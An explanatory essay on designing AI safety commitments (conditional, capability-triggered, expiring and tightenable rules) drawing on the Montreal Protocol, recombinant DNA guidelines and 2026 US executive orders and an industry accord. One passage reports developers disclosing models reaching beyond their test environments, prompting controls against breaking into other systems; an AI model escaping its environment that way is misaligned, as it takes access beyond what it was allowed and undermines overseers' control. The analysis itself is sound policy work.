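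Campaigning for a weak rule may reduce risk more than campaigning for a strong one that is unlikely to pass. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next ten years is 5%. Suppose also that incident reporting would cut this by a tenth, or 0.5 percentage points, and has an 80% chance of becoming law, while licensing would cut it by half, or 2.5 points, but has only a 10% chance. Campaigning for incident reporting would then reduce the risk by 0.4 points on average, and campaigning for licensing would reduce it by 0.25 points. If licensing had a 20% chance of passing, campaigning for it would be the better choice, with an average reduction of 0.5 points.

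These figures are invented. Supporters can campaign for both rules unless passing one makes the other less likely to pass. Someone who thinks incident reporting would do nothing to prevent a catastrophe should still prefer to campaign for licensing, however many people support reporting.

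## Commitments that are small, conditional or temporary

Supporters of incident reporting and supporters of licensing could agree on a minimal commitment instead of choosing between two fixed rules. A minimal commitment is a basic rule or promise that people can accept while disagreeing about stricter ones. They could write into it the conditions that would make it stricter, looser or void. The table lists four ways to do this.

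| Design | Worry it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Binds only if enough others join | Being careful alone while rivals race | Holdouts can block it or free ride on it |
| Starts when a model reaches a measured capability | Paying for protection against dangers that never appear | Someone has to measure the capability in time |
| Expires unless legislators renew it | Being stuck with a bad rule | A deadlock ends the rule |
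| Starts weak, with a procedure for tightening | A mild law that blocks a strict one | The tightening may never come |

Companies and countries in a race have the first worry. The second and third are common in the dismissive camp, and the last in the alarmed camp.

### Joining only if others join

Suppose five developers are considering a safety standard. A developer loses 1 by complying, and each developer that complies gives all five, itself included, a benefit of 0.4. If *k* developers comply, each of them gets 0.4*k* − 1 and each of the others gets 0.4*k*. A developer that complies alone loses 0.6, while if all five comply, each gains 1. But whatever the others do, a developer loses 1 by complying and gets back only 0.4, so without an agreement nobody complies, as in the two-developer prisoner's dilemma.

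An agreement that takes effect only if all five developers sign removes the risk of complying alone. A developer that signs gains 1 if the other four also sign, and neither gains nor loses if one of them refuses, so signing is its best choice. But any one developer can block the agreement, either because it dislikes the standard or because it wants the others to pay for its signature.

If four signatures are enough, no single developer can block the agreement. The four signers gain 0.6 each, and the fifth developer gains 1.6 without committing to anything, compared with 1 if it also signed. Each developer would therefore rather be the only one that doesn't sign. If two developers refuse to sign for this reason, the agreement fails and everyone gets nothing.

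Requiring fewer signatures makes an agreement more likely if refusals are mostly a matter of chance. If each of five developers has an independent 90% chance of signing, requiring four signatures instead of five raises the chance of an agreement from 59% to 92%. The advantage shrinks if the lower threshold tempts developers to stay out.

The four signers can also change the fifth developer's choice. If they can impose a penalty above 0.6 for staying out, it does better by joining. Alternatively, they could pay it 0.7 to join and still gain, because its compliance is worth 0.4 to each of them, or 1.6 in total.

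The Kyoto Protocol on climate change shows how much power a threshold can give a holdout. It could take effect only after 55 countries had ratified it, including developed countries that together produced at least 55% of the developed world's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States withdrew in 2001, the protocol could not take effect without Russia. Russia ratified it in 2004, after the European Union had supported its bid to join the World Trade Organization.

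Conditions can also loosen a commitment. Anthropic has promised to match careful rivals in some circumstances, but OpenAI said in April 2025 that it might relax its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A company that sets either kind of condition needs to know what its rivals do, which it can't learn from a list of signatures.

### Duties that start when a model becomes dangerous

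Congress could require outside testing only for models that can, say, break into a hospital's computers without human help. A senator who thinks no model will be able to do this soon could vote for the rule and expect it to impose little burden, while one who thinks such models are months away would have the rule in place before they arrive.

Most existing laws instead set their thresholds by the computing power used in training. California, New York and Illinois define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). A company can calculate this number before training starts, so it knows which rules will apply.

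But computing power is an imperfect guide to danger. Suppose developers need 4 × 10²⁶ operations today to build a model that can attack hospitals, and better methods halve that number every year. After two years they need only 10²⁶, so an equally dangerous model no longer exceeds the American threshold.

A capability trigger avoids this problem but creates others. A test can miss an ability that users later discover, and a company that runs its own tests has a reason not to look very hard. If testers first examine a model when training is complete, thieves may already have had a chance to steal it, and the company may already be using it internally. To address the alarmed camp's concerns, a trigger would therefore need tests during training, run by someone other than the developer.

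### Rules with an end date

A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. The veto points that make an AI law hard to pass also make it hard to repeal, so someone who doubts a rule may accept it more easily if it will end on its own. Suppose a senator thinks a testing rule would cost the country one unit a year and that Congress would take 15 years to repeal it. He expects a permanent law to cost 15 units. If the rule expires after three years and he sees a 30% chance that Congress will extend it for the other 12, he expects it to cost 6.6 units.

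Supporters take on the opposite risk, because a deadlock when the measure expires favors their opponents. In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years. In 2004 about two-thirds of Americans wanted to keep the ban and 52 senators voted to extend it, but they attached the extension to a bill that then failed, so the ban lapsed.

Expiring laws are more likely to be renewed when someone powerful depends on them. Congress created a foreign surveillance power, Section 702, in 2008 and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024 despite strong objections from privacy advocates. Intelligence agencies use the power constantly and lobby to keep it. A temporary AI law might gain defenders too if it gave companies a benefit that expired with it, such as relief from state laws.

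### How the Montreal Protocol became strict

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best-known example of a weak rule that became strict. It limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), refrigerator and spray-can chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Developed countries agreed to halve their production and use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s, although scientists had not yet established that CFCs caused the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The cuts were too small to stop ozone-destroying chlorine from building up in the atmosphere.

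Negotiators had planned for this. Expert panels would review the evidence at least every four years, and the member countries could then tighten the limits on chemicals already in the treaty. This took a two-thirds majority that also represented at least half of the members' consumption, and the new limits would bind everyone without further ratification. In practice, the members have always agreed by consensus. Adding a new chemical, however, required an amendment, which each country had to ratify.

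In 1990 the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to end most use of CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 developed countries moved their deadline up to 1996. Later amendments covered other chemicals. The most recent, from 2016, limits CFC substitutes that do little harm to ozone but warm the climate.

The treaty also addressed the problem of the fifth developer. It took effect only after at least 11 countries that accounted for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so no country had to act nearly alone. Members then had to stop importing CFCs from countries outside the treaty, which made staying out more expensive. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, money to help them switch. The first three-year budget was $160 million, with up to $80 million more if other large countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Every member of the United Nations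 has now ratified the treaty, and the world has phased out nearly 99% of the ozone-destroying chemicals it covers.

Frontier AI resembles the CFC case in a few ways. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and an even smaller number make the most advanced AI chips, so members of an AI treaty could refuse to sell chips to outsiders. American CFC manufacturers wanted an international rule partly because they feared a national one that would bind only them, and AI companies have a similar reason to want rules that also cover their rivals.

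AI differs from CFCs more than it resembles them. People used CFCs to keep food cold, and manufacturers could develop substitutes. With AI, the dangerous ability is often what customers are paying for. A model that finds security flaws, for example, helps both the engineers who fix them and the criminals who exploit them. Also, no country expected CFCs to give it a military advantage. A review every four years would be far too slow for AI.

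Cheating is also harder to detect in AI than with CFCs. When emissions of one banned CFC rose after 2012, scientists used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions fell. Inspectors can look for large data centers, but they can't use air samples to find out what a company is training there.

In the United States, Congress could copy the tightening procedure by letting an agency raise safety standards as models improve. Congress would have to grant this power explicitly, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that agencies need clear authorization from Congress for decisions of great economic and political significance. People in the dismissive camp may regard such a procedure as a strict law in disguise, but they would have less reason to if the agency could also loosen the standards when the evidence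 was reassuring.

### Guidelines in place of a law

American rules on recombinant DNA started strict and became looser. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria. Some feared this could create a new disease, and in 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone the riskiest experiments. After a conference at Asilomar in California in 1975, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for much of America's medical research, issued guidelines in June 1976. The agency banned a few kinds of experiment and required safer laboratories for the riskier ones it allowed. Researchers who broke the rules could lose their grants, but companies that didn't take NIH money were free to ignore them.

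In 1977 members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills, many of them meant to close that gap. Senator Edward Kennedy proposed a national commission to regulate the research. Supporters disagreed about whether federal law should override stricter local rules, as supporters of AI regulation do now. Scientists who had called for caution three years earlier lobbied against the bills and presented new evidence that weakened laboratory bacteria were very unlikely to cause an epidemic. Kennedy withdrew support for his own bill in September, and Congress passed none of them. NIH began to loosen its guidelines the next year.

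Both the guidelines and the new evidence made a law seem less urgent, and it is hard to say which mattered more. The softer rules appear to have worked, as nobody has traced an epidemic to this research, but the danger may just have been small to begin with. If it had been large, one careless company outside the guidelines could have caused an epidemic.

NIH could also punish researchers by withdrawing their funding. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients abroad with genetically altered cells without his university's approval, and NIH took away some of his funding. The White House lacks this sanction with the leading AI developers, which don't depend on research grants. The government could refuse to buy from a developer that breaks its commitments, but only if it were willing to do without the product.

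### The June order

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 combined a capability trigger with voluntary participation. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, called it a fundamental shift from the administration's earlier hands-off approach. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI had already agreed to let the Commerce Department's AI center, CAISI, evaluate early versions of their models, according to Giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

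Under the order, agencies led by the National Security Agency (NSA) had 60 days to create classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director would then decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). A developer may ask whether its model qualifies and, if it does, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. Latham & Watkins point out that the 30 days come before the release to these partners, not the public release, so officials would see a model earlier than in an ordinary pre-release check.

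The length of the review was a compromise. An earlier draft allowed the government up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14 (BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026). The White House had planned a signing ceremony for 21 May but postponed it over concerns that the order could make America less competitive (Taft, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*).

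Officials finished the detailed framework by the deadline of 1 August, but the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Some secrecy is justified, since a published hacking test could help attackers or let companies train their models to pass it. But secrecy also keeps a developer from knowing whether its rivals have submitted their models, so the framework does little to reassure a company that fears being the only careful one.

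A developer can refuse to take part without breaking any rule, but it might hesitate to do so given how the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic ten days later.

### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and executives from six companies signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". (On the same day he signed an executive order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which is a separate matter, as The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) makes clear.) Each company promised four layers of controls, which Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out in detail:

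- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially in hacking, biology and chemistry, and that keep it from breaking into other systems
- an internal team to check that these controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator to check the same controls
- an independent committee of the board of directors to receive reports from everyone involved and see that the company acts on them

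The promise about breaking into other systems responds to earlier incidents. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed cases in which models reached beyond their test environments.

Auditors assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends, so a developer with weak controls that work as designed could pass. None of the four layers requires a company to delay a model, whatever the auditor finds, and the auditor's reports go to the company's own board. The signers did agree to meet regularly and update their standards, which gives them a way to make the accord stricter. But any company can decline stricter standards, whereas the Montreal Protocol had a voting rule for adopting them.

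The accord also doesn't cover Microsoft, Amazon or any Chinese developer. The six signers said they would go ahead whether or not the law required it, so they haven't made their promise conditional on anyone else.

On 3 December members of the administration's AI task force, chaired by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, agreed on dates with the six companies. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will put the technical controls in place. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The White House, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, said the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance.

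Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's judgment that the meeting "adds heft" to a nonbinding agreement. That seems fair, because a promise to hire an auditor is almost impossible to break without a deadline, and now reporters can ask each company for its auditor's name on 1 January. The January standards will be harder to judge because each company writes its own.

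The administration has announced no penalty for missing a date. The Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken public promise as a deceptive business practice, but it would struggle to prove that a company had failed to "aim" for a meeting.

### What happened to the Seoul promises

The same six developers had already made a more demanding promise. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories agreed to publish safety plans before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

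By March 2025, 12 of the 20 companies had published a plan, according to a count by the evaluator METR. The eight that hadn't included the French developer Mistral and all three Chinese developers that had signed. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published plans before the Seoul summit, so at most nine of the other 17 companies published one because of it. xAI met the deadline only with a draft. It promised a final version within three months and took about six.

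Publishing a plan was easier than following it. In August 2025, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking its promise to be open about safety testing when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Google faced no penalty. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. That is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks are too high, but each company sets its own limits and can claim to be within them.

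| | What companies promise | Who checks | If a company breaks its word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Safety plans, and no model above their own risk limits | Nobody officially | Bad publicity |
| June order (2026) | Nothing, unless they choose to take part | The NSA and other agencies | No stated penalty |
| White House accord (2026) | Four layers of controls and audits | Auditors whom they hire, and their own boards | No stated penalty |

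International statements since then have not closed the gap. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), signed in November, says that no state, company or international organization can manage all the risks alone. This describes a collective action problem well but does not solve it.

### Do promises replace laws or prepare them?

People who want a law often fear that voluntary promises will make one seem unnecessary. The political scientists Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz tested this fear in experiments on environmental policy, published in 2019. They told voters, activists and government officials about voluntary programs by companies and asked what regulation they wanted. Fairly modest programs made all three groups less eager for strict laws. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part, so the White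 House accord may reduce support for a law less without Microsoft and Amazon.

Some reactions to the accord fit this pattern. Trump told reporters that AI firms should police themselves, according to Mascellino, and Basu (2026) summed up the accord's terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Londono (2026), at the libertarian think tank the Cato Institute, welcomed the accord in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a path toward self-regulation, though he thought it left questions unanswered. But these people mostly opposed new laws before the accord, so it can't have changed their minds.

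The public doesn't seem to have lost interest in a law. The Reuters/Ipsos poll that found majorities of both parties favoring stricter regulation began the day after the signing. The poll is weak evidence, since many respondents had probably not heard of the accord and the pollsters had no matching survey from the week before. Members of Congress also proposed stronger bills in December than they had in June.

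Other people expect voluntary promises to lead to binding rules. Ropes & Gray argue that a voluntary framework with many participants tends to become the expected standard, and that a court can then treat a company that ignored it as careless. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) suggests that the June framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight. Law firms have an interest in telling clients to prepare for new rules, so their predictions deserve some caution. The accord's signers wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time, and the White House is considering this, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

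California provides better evidence because a voluntary practice has already become law there. Leading developers began publishing safety plans in 2023, the Seoul signers promised to do so in 2024, and in 2025 S.B. 53 made it a legal duty for large developers. Companies could hardly call the duty unworkable when they were already publishing plans. But S.B. 53 turned only part of the Seoul promise into law, since it does not forbid developers to release a model whose risks are too high. Voluntary practice may have made the law easier to pass but also limited how strict it could be.

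The history of recombinant DNA supports both sides. Congress dropped its bills while the NIH guidelines were in force, but in 1977 the city of Cambridge made the same guidelines binding on every laboratory in the city, including private ones. Some other towns and states did something similar. Local politicians with no expertise in biology could adopt rules that scientists had already written.

A promise probably does more to prepare for a law when outsiders can check whether companies keep it. If all six companies name credible auditors by the end of December, Congress will have a working practice to copy, and opponents will be able to argue that no law is needed. If one of them misses the date, supporters of a law can name the company and the promise it broke, which they could not do when the accord had no deadlines.
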